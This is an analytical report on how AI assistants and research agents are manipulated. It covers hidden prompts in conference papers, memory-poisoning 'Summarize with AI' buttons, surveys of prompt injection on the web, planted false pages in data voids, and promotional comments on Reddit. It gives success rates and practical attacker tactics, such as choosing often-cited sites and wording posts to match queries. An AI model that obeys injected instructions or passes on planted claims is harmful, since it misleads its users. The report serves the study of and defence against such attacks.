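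ICML agreed with Lin on the principle. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), it called hidden prompts that seek a good review scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers weren't allowed to use AI. It compared the prompts to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. Publishers differed on whether reviewers could use AI. Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature allowed some use.

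In its statement, ICML accepted hidden prompts meant to detect AI use, and the following year it used them itself. The organisers hid instructions in every submitted paper that told an AI to include telltale phrases in its review. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that this exposed hundreds of reviewers who had broken the rules. Many ICML reviewers also submit papers, and the conference punished those who had broken the rules by rejecting their submissions. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) counts 497 rejected papers, about 2% of all submissions.

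NeurIPS, another large AI conference, then did the same and got more complaints. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for it, found a hidden prompt in a paper, assumed that the authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding a prompt in a second paper.

### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember

An applicant's hidden prompt affects at most one decision. Companies have tried to influence assistants for longer by using the memory feature, which carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next.

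Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes how companies use "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to plant instructions in an assistant's memory. Most of the big assistants accept links that open a new conversation with a message already filled in, and the button contains such a link. The message asks the assistant to summarise the page, as the visitor wanted, but also to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that, it may favour the company weeks later, when the visitor asks for a recommendation and has forgotten about the button.

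Ranking instructions by source doesn't help much, because the request to remember something arrives as a message that appears to be the user's own, and the assistant is supposed to follow its user's instructions.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the trend to free, ready-made code for adding the buttons, which its promoters described as a growth hack, and to website plugins that do the same job. Hardly any of the companies can have needed an expert, since someone who can install a plugin can do this without knowing what a prompt injection is.

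The figure of 50 is a count of different prompts, so it doesn't show how many people clicked. Microsoft also doesn't show that any customer got a skewed recommendation, and its example of a finance chief who signs a bad multi-year contract is invented. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. It is unknown what the 31 companies gained, and they may not know themselves. Users can check the saved memories in their assistant's settings and delete any they don't recognise.

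### How common hidden instructions are on the web

Anyone can search the open web, unlike CVs and emails, which are private. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched pages at 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 known phrases, using an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000, across only 285 sites.

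Two other search tools, which scan internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The researchers sorted them by purpose, and an instruction could have more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop an AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
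| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Extract secrets or system prompts | 13 | 0.1% |

How many of the instructions are malicious depends on the definition. The disruptive group includes 157 attempts to run commands, such as ones that delete files or a database. Together with the 13 attempts to extract information, these make up about 1% of the total. Counting self-promotion as well raises the share to about 11%. Khodayari and colleagues class the whole disruptive group as offensive, which would make most of the instructions hostile. But a site owner who feeds nonsense to a program copying the site may see that as self-defence.

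Most of this took little skill. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and the most common was an instruction for the AI to return random numbers. In the Common Crawl pages, site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions on their own sites, as Narayanan did, while under 2% were in comments and other user contributions. The instructions also tend to stay in place. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then.

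Google searched Common Crawl and formed a similar impression. It found pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, and attempts by businesses to get themselves recommended. One of these promotional prompts was more elaborate and seemed to come from an automated SEO tool. Another site tried to lure AI visitors to a page of text that never finishes loading. Google saw few attempts to steal data, and thought an instruction to delete the user's files was unlikely to succeed. Most of the malicious examples seemed to come from individual website owners who were experimenting or joking, without using the stronger methods researchers had already published.

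Google also reported that malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the underlying numbers, so this could mean a few dozen more pages or many thousands. Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would miss a carefully reworded attack, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. Crude attempts are the easiest to find, so the web is probably somewhat more dangerous than these results suggest.

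### Whether current assistants obey

Non-experts can easily put an instruction where an assistant will read it. Khodayari and colleagues also tested how models respond to such instructions. They took 100 different instructions from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presenting each page in four formats, for 5,200 attempts in all.

Closed models, which included OpenAI's GPT models, followed the hidden instruction in 5 of 800 attempts, or 0.6%. Small open models followed it in 4.2% of attempts, and in 8% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text, probably because this removed the code showing that the text was hidden. Closed models pointed out the instruction in a quarter of their attempts. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

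These success rates are for instructions that people have actually put on the web, many of them crude. A better-written instruction might work much better, and ICML's did. Its reviewers were presumably using ordinary chatbots in early 2026, and the hidden text worked often enough to catch hundreds of them. This doesn't give a success rate, because the conference can't know how many other assistants ignored the text. ICML's instruction had the advantage of asking for a few harmless phrases in a review the user had requested anyway, whereas most of the instructions on the web tell the model to abandon its task. Specialists also designed it and could test it first. A job applicant normally gets one try per employer and never finds out how the software responded.

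Developers have published less about how often hidden instructions succeed. Microsoft says that it blocks known injection patterns in Copilot and separates the user's instructions from outside content, but its account of recommendation poisoning gives no success rate, and Google's account of its web search gives none for Gemini. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

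The 0.6% also comes from a test in which the models could only write a summary. An attacker can gain more from a rare success against an assistant that can send email or spend money. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because assistants can now do more and partly because attackers can use AI to automate their work.

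## One false web page: a reporter's hoax and a controlled experiment

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, got ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to tell people that he was a champion hot-dog eater. He wrote an article full of made-up facts, with no hidden instructions, put it on his personal website and waited for the assistants to find it.

### The hot-dog champion

Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, a search engine optimization specialist, who told him that this kind of manipulation was widespread. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says he wanted to see whether it was as easy as publishing a blog post. He chose a silly subject partly to get attention and partly because calling himself the best tech reporter might have been unethical.

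His article ranked tech journalists by their results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which doesn't exist. He put himself first, followed by some reporters he had invented and some real ones who had given him permission. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that he credited himself with eating 7.5 hot dogs. He said the article took him 20 minutes to write.

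Less than 24 hours later, the Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Landymore gives Claude credit for this in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, while Gizmodo says it may just have been slower to pick up the page. Some of the other assistants' answers included a note that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying that it wasn't satire, and for a while the assistants seemed to treat it more seriously.

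Germain needed no programming and no money beyond the cost of a website he already had. Someone without a website could post on a public platform instead. But the reports don't include how many times he asked or how often an answer left him out, so the hoax doesn't give a success rate. He also picked a topic with no competing pages. Gizmodo checked how often people search for it and found almost no searches, so almost nobody would ever see the result. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* lists the hoax as an AI incident in which harm occurred. That seems to overstate the harm, since most of the people who asked the question were probably journalists testing the trick.

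Landymore explains that the assistants had no answer in their training data, so they searched the web and found Germain's page. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) describes the hoax as an attack on training data, but one day is much too short for such an attack to work.

### What changed after the publicity

After the BBC published Germain's story, other outlets picked it up and people began testing assistants with questions about hot dogs. On 23 February, eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) reported that ChatGPT no longer used Germain's article and offered joking guesses instead. Gemini still referred to the article but described it as satirical. The trick still worked on AI Overviews late that night, according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026). Gizmodo asked in slightly different words and got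 an AI Overview stating that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. These results may differ because of the date, the wording or chance.

Gizmodo suspected that the companies had updated their products. They may have, but the answers could also have changed without an update, because an assistant that searched the web would now find several articles explaining the hoax. Less than four hours after Schneier posted about it, a reader commented that Grok had described the hoax and mentioned Schneier's blog.

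A second hoax makes a general fix look unlikely. Germain had also published a list of the best hula-hooping traffic cops, all invented. Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for the topic while interviewing him for Scientific American after the BBC story came out. The AI Overview drew on his page and described a Miami officer who managed traffic while spinning three hoops.

At least one attempt to copy the trick failed. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article that put her first in a later contest, which Germain remembers as being in Paris. An AI assistant, either Google's or ChatGPT (he can't recall which), still named Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because his claim was now backed by the BBC article and several blog posts, even though the BBC article called it false. This is only one case, and the explanation is Germain's own, but it fits the idea that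 a false page works best when nobody else has written about its subject.

Google told the BBC that its ranking systems keep search results 99% free of spam. Even if that's right, the figure is an average over all searches, so it's weak evidence about the results for a topic that only one page covers.

### Data voids

Researchers call such a search topic, on which little or no reliable material exists, a data void. The term comes from Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. He developed the idea with danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher and the founder of the institute Data & Society.

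In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. A search for it returned mostly pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town in the country. They argue, but did not test, that anyone could fairly easily get onto the first page of results by writing some new pages containing the name and doing a little search engine optimization. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines at the time returned whatever they had, without ever indicating that there wasn't enough information.

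*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019) describes five ways manipulators exploit gaps in search results. The fastest is to use breaking news. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, and people who had never heard of the town suddenly searched for it. Manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to connect the town, and then the gunman, with the left-wing movement Antifa. Within hours they had influenced the first page of results. Newsweek's headline attributed the claim to far-right media, but the results page cut off the attribution.

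Manipulators can also create a void by coining a new term, publishing material about it and then getting other people to use it. Exploiting outdated terms takes longer. Writers tend to abandon an old term before the public stops searching for it, so the results come from whoever still publishes under that name. Manipulators can also fragment a concept by using different phrases for the same subject, so that each phrase leads to separate pages. In 2018, for instance, two differently worded searches about sexual abuse at the Vatican returned different material with different politics. The last strategy uses "problematic queries", such as the question of whether the Holocaust happened. Conspiracy theorists have addressed these loaded questions in the same words people search for, but reliable writers may never have done so.

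This only works if someone searches for the term, so manipulators plant the term where people will come across it, such as in a Wikipedia article or on talk radio. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that a Wikipedia article had prompted him to search for a phrase about crimes by black people against white people. At the time, hardly anyone but white supremacists used that phrase on websites. A murderer's account of his own motives is poor evidence of what caused them, but Roof's shows how someone can end up in a void without looking for one.

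### Fifty-six invented topics

Golebiewski and boyd described five strategies for manipulating search results when those results were lists of links. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (October 2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested whether the same strategies work on AI search.

Two of the researchers drafted 90 false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. The others rejected any that might cause harm or didn't fit a strategy. They also asked ChatGPT about each topic to check that it could find little or nothing about it. That left 56 topics. One claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Another used the made-up name "dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication, and a third was that governments were using 5G towers to push people into the countryside.

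The team then had ChatGPT write one web page for each topic, 700 to 1,000 words long, and checked every page by hand. The pages contained markers, such as the name of an invented professor who had studied the colour of aircraft. The team published them on three kinds of site. Twenty went on a domain more than six years old that already had links from other sites. Another 21 went on new sites that the researchers submitted to Google by hand. The remaining 15 went on new sites that they left for search engines to discover.

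Twenty-five days after publication, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro questions about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which produced 504 answers. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer cited the planted page, used its content without citing it or just listed the link.

The planted content appeared in 31% of the answers, and the assistant cited the page in nearly all of these. The study cost $1,080, or about $19 per page, and some of that presumably paid for research that an attacker wouldn't need.

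### Where the page was published

The type of site made the largest difference.

| Type of site | Pages | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established domain (high visibility) | 20 | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google (medium) | 21 | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New site, not submitted (low) | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 15 low-visibility pages failed in all 135 attempts, and leaving them out raises the overall success rate to 42.3%. The medium-visibility sites differed mainly in that their pages were submitted to Google, so that step probably accounts for most of the gap. A beginner who only puts a false page online may well fail, but submitting it to Google takes more knowledge than skill. An old domain with a reputation is harder to get, although many people already own one. Germain's personal site existed before the hoax, which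 may have given him an advantage he hadn't thought about.

Guerra and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the three assistants, and conclude that users can't protect themselves much by switching. The totals are close, at 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others, but the table shows two large differences in opposite directions. Gemini used pages on the established domain twice as often as ChatGPT did, and pages on the new sites only a third as often. The researchers' statistical model estimates a single effect for each assistant, so it couldn't have detected this. With about 20 pages of each kind, the exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable, but the choice of assistant may matter more than the paper suggests. Switching still doesn't help a user who doesn't know what kind of site the false claim is on.

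### How the page was written

The researchers expected good technique to help. Generative engine optimization (GEO), the work of making a brand or page appear in AI-written answers, is already an industry, and earlier papers had suggested 15 features of a page that might affect whether it appears.

To narrow these down, the team gave ChatGPT 282 hard research questions from an existing benchmark and compared the pages it retrieved or cited with those it didn't. Accurate technical terms and statistics each more than doubled the odds that ChatGPT would retrieve a page. Fluent prose lowered the odds by about a third, which is surprising and may reflect some other feature of the well-written pages.

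The team chose five features for the main experiment: technical terms, statistics, citations, safety advice and a summary near the top. It included all five in 46 of the planted pages and removed them from the other ten. The features made no detectable difference. With only ten pages in the second group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it does rule out a doubling of the odds. When an assistant has only one page to use, that page apparently doesn't need much polish. All 56 pages were competently written, though, so the result may not apply to very badly written ones.

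The choice of strategy mattered more. Claims attached to a recent event did best, with about 3.6 times the average odds of success. One page claimed that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding, and all nine answers about it cited the page. Loaded questions did worst, at about 0.3 times the average odds. Guerra and colleagues suggest that such questions may make the assistants more cautious, but they didn't test this. Some topics were much easier to exploit than others, even after the researchers accounted for everything they varied.

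### Sceptical questions and warnings

The 31% includes answers that warned the reader about the false page, so it isn't the rate at which assistants endorsed a false claim. Of the 149 answers that cited or used planted content, 40 (26.8%) contained a warning, such as a remark that the claim was unconfirmed. In the other 109, about 22% of all answers, assistants passed on planted material without a warning. That share rises to 30% if the low-visibility pages are left out.

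| Tone of the question | Planted content appeared | Share of cited or used content with a warning | Answers with planted content and no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Neutral | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% | 15% |

A sceptical tone barely reduced how often the planted content appeared, and the differences in that column could easily be chance. It did increase warnings, and that effect was statistically significant. Guerra and colleagues call this weak protection, which is fair, since even ChatGPT, the assistant that warned sceptical users most often, did so only 54% of the time. Overall, users who expressed doubt received unflagged planted content in 15% of answers rather than 25%. That is a worthwhile gain from a few extra words, although someone excited by a rumour may not think to add them.

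### The user already has to be asking

Every question in the experiment was about the planted claim. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a parent who has already heard of an imaginary children's supplement called Ulvexa, perhaps on a parenting forum, and asks whether it is safe. They didn't test whether a planted page could get Ulvexa into the answer when a parent asks which supplements are safe for children. That would be much more valuable to a seller and presumably much harder, because the page would have to compete with everything else on the subject. The 31% therefore applies only to people the attacker has already reached in some other way.

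How the attacker reaches users may also affect what they type. When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to the neutral questions, the success rate across the three assistants rose from 31% to 39%. Asking the assistant to look for newer discussions raised it only to 34%.

The strong result for breaking news also needs careful interpretation. After Sutherland Springs, manipulators had a few hours before news reports began to appear. Guerra and colleagues waited ten days before asking their first questions and took their final results on day 25. Their claims lasted that long because no journalist was going to investigate the colour of small aircraft. Germain's hoax shows that a page's claims can appear in an assistant's answers within a day, but neither test shows that a single page can keep them there once real reporting arrives. Guerra and colleagues attached only one topic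 to a heavily covered story, the Epstein case, and that manipulation succeeded in only one of nine attempts.

In other respects, an attacker could do better than the experiment. The researchers published only one page per topic, but an attacker could publish several that appeared to confirm one another. The researchers also noticed that ChatGPT's website revealed the detailed search queries ChatGPT wrote in response to their questions. These queries could help an attacker decide how to word a page, so the team reported the problem to OpenAI.

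Researchers, not beginners, ran the experiment, and they spent hours choosing topics that would count as voids. Most of that effort went into making the test fair and harmless, which a seller of Ulvexa could skip. But the seller would have to persuade parents to look up Ulvexa, and the $1,080 doesn't include the cost of that.

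## Ordinary posts on sites that assistants cite

An old, well-linked domain mattered more for Guerra and colleagues' false pages than any feature of the writing. People who don't own such a domain can still publish on one, because many of the sites that assistants cite let any account holder post. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published a study of how well this works. They identified the sites that ten AI search platforms cite, tried to post on 22 of those sites, and then planted invented claims to see which claims appeared in the platforms' answers.

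### Who can post where assistants look

The team wrote 120 questions about products, technical details, current events and matters of opinion, roughly half in Chinese and half in English. In March 2026 they put each question once to ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese platforms. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites.

Every platform cited some sites more than others, but the most-cited sites differed between platforms. DeepSeek's top 20 sites supplied 21% of its citations, while the top 20 on Baidu's Wenxin supplied 71%. Reddit ranked first on Google and Grok, YouTube on Perplexity, and Wikipedia on ChatGPT, though with only 3.2% of ChatGPT's citations. Baidu's own sites supplied 24% of Wenxin's citations, about 14 times their share on other platforms. Someone who finds a site that one assistant often cites may therefore need a different site for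 another.

Ordinary users could publish on about eight of the ten sites that a typical AI platform cited most. A citation of YouTube may lead to a broadcaster's channel, though, so this figure doesn't show what share of the cited pages ordinary users wrote.

Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, collected 4,200 answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to questions about politics in Japan and the United States. Around 30% of the citations were to sites such as Reddit, X and personal blogs, where anyone who registers can publish. However, the answers tended to follow these sites less closely than sites that are harder to publish on.

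In April, Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts on each of 22 sites and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. On 15 sites, the barriers to both registering and posting were low or medium. On 18, posts appeared within minutes or with no visible delay. The team chose sites that assistants cited often or widely and that seemed to allow posting, so 15 out of 22 doesn't represent cited sites in general.

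Reddit was one of the harder sites to post on. An email address is enough to join, but new accounts need karma, the points that other users award, and many communities are strict about deleting posts. Toutiao, a Chinese news app, required 1,000 followers, and Yahoo accepted articles only from partner media. Sohu required real-name identification. CSDN, a site for programmers, allowed two posts a day, which hinders mass posting but hardly affects someone who needs only one post. Despite these restrictions, Sohu and CSDN later proved to be among the best places to plant a claim.

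### Three topics and 27 posts

For the main planting experiment, Liu and colleagues made up an ergonomic keyboard and an engineering method for spacecraft fuel tanks. They also made up a report, with a precise statistic, on the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They published one article per topic on each of nine sites that the platforms favoured. ChatGPT drafted the articles and the researchers edited them. Each article contained markers, such as the name of an institute that doesn't exist.

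For the next seven days they asked every platform five questions a day about each topic. Eight of the ten platforms cited a post about the invented engineering method at least once, but a single citation in about 35 answers was enough to count. Across all three topics, 176 of 1,004 answers (17.5%) cited a post, and 75 (7.5%) repeated a marker.

The paper also gives much higher rates, which it counts from the day a platform first cited a post. The last column below is a rough estimate for the whole week, assuming the 1,004 answers were split evenly between the topics.

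| Topic | Platforms that cited a post | Answers citing a post, from first citation | Answers repeating a marker, from first citation | Answers citing a post, whole week (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering method | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% | 39% |
| Real debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% | 5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% | 9% |

Both sets of citation rates count the same 176 citing answers. Counting from the first citation reduces the total number of answers from 1,004 to 375, because it excludes the days before a platform first cited the post and any platform that never cited it. Tencent's Yuanbao, for example, scores 100% on the engineering method based on five answers from the last day of the week. Over the whole week, it would score about 14%.

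The higher rates show how a post does once a platform has found it, so the 17.5% is more useful to someone deciding whether to post at all.

Of the three topics, the debate about programmers is the closest to what people really ask, and the planted articles did worst on it. They competed with many existing pages, and the markers appeared in only three answers all week after the first citations. Existing coverage can't be the whole explanation, because nobody had written about the invented keyboard before, yet only three platforms cited the articles about it. A question about which keyboard to buy may have many good answers that don't involve an unknown brand. Liu and colleagues changed the subject, the kind of question and the amount of coverage at once, and acknowledge that they can't separate the effects.

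Assistants often cited a post without repeating the claim it was meant to spread. On the engineering method, Perplexity cited a post in 37% of answers after its first citation but never repeated a marker. ChatGPT repeated one in 10% of answers, Google in 6%, Grok in 53% and ByteDance's Doubao in 66%. Grok had averaged 52 citations per question in the earlier survey, so a citation from it means little by itself, but its repeating a marker in half of its answers is a serious result.

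### Ten more inventions

The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a door latch, a snack shop, a TV show and a bookstore. Each topic got only three posts, on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, the sites that had worked best before. Nine of the ten topics appeared in answers, all within two days. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker. These rates cover the whole week and all ten platforms, so they can be compared with the earlier rates of 17.5% and 7.5%.

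They are higher partly because every topic was invented and the team already knew which sites worked. Markers rose proportionally more than citations. The number of answers with a marker was less than half the number with a citation in the first experiment, but almost equal to it in the second.

The paper reports a margin of error of about two percentage points on either side of the 32.4%. That margin treats the 2,100 answers as independent trials, but it would be more realistic to count ten trials, one for each topic. The share of answers citing a post ranged from 0% for a scented storage box to 58% for a photography project, so the share for an eleventh topic could fall almost anywhere in that range. The storage box post apparently went uncited because the assistants mistook the box's name for something else. DeepSeek never cited a post on any of the ten topics.

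### Choosing the site or posting more

Liu and colleagues next tested whether posting more could make up for a poorly chosen site. They wrote two matching articles about each of five obscure travel destinations, one for a site that assistants often cited and one for a site that assistants rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first citation or marker in all five pairs. The team then kept adding posts to the other sites. The most successful of these needed 20 posts before any assistant picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog got no citations in a week.

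This comparison is flawed because Liu and colleagues say they balanced the opinions in the articles, but their list of markers gives the favoured site the attractive facts about the destination in all five pairs and the other site the complaints. Assistants may prefer to cite positive travel articles, but that is unlikely to explain 40 failures in a row, and the new sites that Guerra and colleagues didn't submit to Google failed just as completely. Adding posts to a blog doesn't help if a search engine hasn't indexed the blog.

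Posting more articles on a site that assistants often cite brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. The team gave six invented gadgets between one and 20 articles each on Sohu. One article led to 24 citations across the ten platforms, two led to 61, ten to 80 and 20 to 128. Twenty articles therefore brought about five times as many citations as one. ChatGPT never cited any of them. Each gadget was a different topic, so some of the increase could be luck.

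All of this posting could be done for free, but vendors also sell it as a service. The team bought 13 posts for $14.

### What remained after deletion

The team left the 27 original articles up for 11 days, then deleted them all and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the engineering method on all four days, and several other platforms occasionally cited deleted posts. Citations for the debate about programmers had disappeared by the first day after deletion.

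Stored copies are one likely reason. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) changed their own test pages and measured how long AI search services kept giving the old version. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had downloaded a new version, about 60% of its answers still reflected the old one. The study tested changed pages rather than deleted ones and didn't include Doubao, so it can't confirm the cause of the four-day delay. But it shows that a moderator who removes a false post may have to wait before assistants stop repeating it.

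### Pages that keep coming back

Adding a comment to an existing page takes even less work than writing an article, and is worthwhile if assistants keep returning to that page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, first released in May 2026, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov at Cornell Tech looked for such pages for research agents, which are assistants that run many searches for one question and write a report with citations.

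People may phrase a question about cancelling an internet contract in dozens of ways, but the web has a limited number of helpful threads on the subject, and search engines tend to rank the same ones well for most phrasings. A research agent is even more likely to find those threads because it runs several related searches for every question. STORM, one of three open-source agents in the study, collected an average of 28 pages per question.

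Zhang and colleagues gave the agents 176 questions in 11 groups, each on one topic, such as brunch in Detroit or dating apps for divorced men over 50. User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and most of it came from Reddit. In at least ten of the 11 groups, the agents retrieved the same editable page for two or more questions. The highest rate for a single page was 48% of the questions on its topic.

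404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reported that agents cite user-generated content in roughly half of all queries, which seems to misread that maximum. The researchers also picked topics where community advice was likely to appear, so even the 17% to 23% is probably too high for questions in general.

Given the same questions, commercial agents differed widely in how often they cited user-generated content. It supplied 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, and 102 user-generated pages appeared more than once. OpenAI's equivalent cited only three user-generated pages among 748 citations. It may have read others without citing them, but on this evidence a Reddit comment is much more likely to reach a Gemini user than an OpenAI user.

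### Thirteen extra words

The researchers used software that sat between each agent and Google's search results, and posted nothing on the live web. Only when the agent's own searches brought up the target page did the software add about 13 words to the text the agent received, recommending an invented product or business. An attack counted as successful if the finished report mentioned the invented name.

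This makes the arithmetic simple. The agent had no other way to learn the name, and reports never mentioned it unless the altered page had come up. So:

chance of a mention = chance that the altered page is returned × chance of a mention once it is

For the agent Co-STORM, the altered page came up in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of the reports from those runs mentioned the name. That is about 31% of all reports (0.606 × 0.506).

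| Agent | Altered page returned | Name mentioned once returned | Name mentioned overall | Overall, with three altered pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 32.8% |

The study emphasises the range of 38% to 51% in the third column, which counts only the occasions when the page came up. An attacker who wants to know how many readers will see the name needs the fourth column.

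The formula also explains why some topics are safe. No agent's searches returned the target page for weight-loss supplements, so the first factor was zero and the wording of the comment made no difference. For cryptocurrency, the obstacle was the second factor. STORM retrieved the altered page for some questions but never mentioned the invented coin, whereas it mentioned an invented roadside assistance company every time it retrieved the page for that topic. The exact rates are unreliable because there were only 11 or 22 questions on each of these topics.

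Both factors are probably lower in real life. Zhang and colleagues chose each target page from records of what the same agent had retrieved for the same questions, which an outsider wouldn't have. The 13 added words had such a large effect because the agents usually saw only a search snippet of about 25 words, so the addition made up a third of the text. A real commenter can't choose which sentence of a long thread Google shows in its snippet.

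In a second test, the researchers avoided the snippet problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with roughly 130 words of promotion at the end. When they altered three pages, 18% to 31% of all reports mentioned the name. That is lower than with snippets but still substantial, especially since the bottom of a thread is the worst position for a comment.

The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, which is old and small by 2026 standards, and the second factor depends heavily on the model. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They inserted manipulated results into the search results themselves, so they measured only what happens after an attacker's content is found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, GPT-5.4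 mini did so in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%.

If a page came up 60.6% of the time, as it did for Co-STORM, those rates would give an overall chance of 0% to 19%. This is only an illustration, because the two studies planted different material and Chen, Ren and colleagues counted recommendations rather than mentions.

The test also compares ordinary claims with hidden instructions on the same models. Hidden instructions worked in 0.3% of cases on average. A single fake page that looked like an institution's worked in 14%, and three fake results that agreed and apparently came from unrelated sources worked in 25%. Only adding different sources helped, not repeating the same one. Someone with accounts on several sites may therefore do better by posting once on each than by posting many times on one.

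### A supplement that doesn't exist

Companies seem to have been doing this while Zhang and colleagues were simulating it. In June, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and longevity, was banning new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Its moderators said companies selling these products were using the community to get into AI answers.

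The Cornell Tech researchers responded with another simulation. They searched Reddit communities for posts by people deciding whether to take any of about 30 compounds, most with little good evidence behind them, and turned the posts into 460 questions for Co-STORM. This time the added text promoted a compound that doesn't exist.

The altered text came up for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and 46 of those 99 reports (46.5%) named the fake compound, which is 10% of all the questions. The 21.5% is about a third of Co-STORM's figure in the main test, because people's questions about their own health and medication overlap less than the main test's 11 differently worded questions about brunch. The 46.5% is almost the same as in the main test.

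Naming a compound is a weaker result than recommending it outright. In the paper's example, the report cited Reddit for the claim that some users had switched to the fake compound for better results. Still, someone already considering an unapproved peptide might well look up the fake one. If 1,000 people asked such questions, about 100 would read about a compound that a seller had made up.

### What takes an account and what takes research

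Someone with no technical skill can open an account, have ChatGPT draft an article and paste it into a form in perhaps an hour. They can post a 13-word comment just as easily. Hal Triedman, one of the Cornell Tech researchers, told 404 Media that the way to attack these systems is "usually so much dumber than you think it is".

But both teams chose their sites deliberately, Liu and colleagues from their citation survey and Zhang and colleagues from the agents' retrieval records. Choosing sites this way raises the first factor in the formula, and the 20 and 40 posts on unfavoured sites show that skipping this step can make manipulation harder.

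A beginner could do a rougher version in an afternoon by asking an assistant a dozen variations of one question and noting which threads it keeps citing. This would probably be good enough for a narrow topic and a single assistant, though neither study tested it with beginners.

Triedman adds that the commenter should match the wording of popular questions, because models tend to favour text that resembles the query, and should evade moderators for as long as possible. Matching the wording is easy, but it's less clear how hard it is to evade moderators. Zhang and colleagues write that commenting on Reddit isn't hard, while Liu and colleagues rated Reddit among the most difficult sites for a new account. Both could be right, because Reddit's communities set many of their own rules, and one comment attracts less attention than a series of promotional posts. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure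 how long a planted comment would survive, but their automatic filters struggled to tell planted text from real comments, and a volunteer moderator may not do much better.

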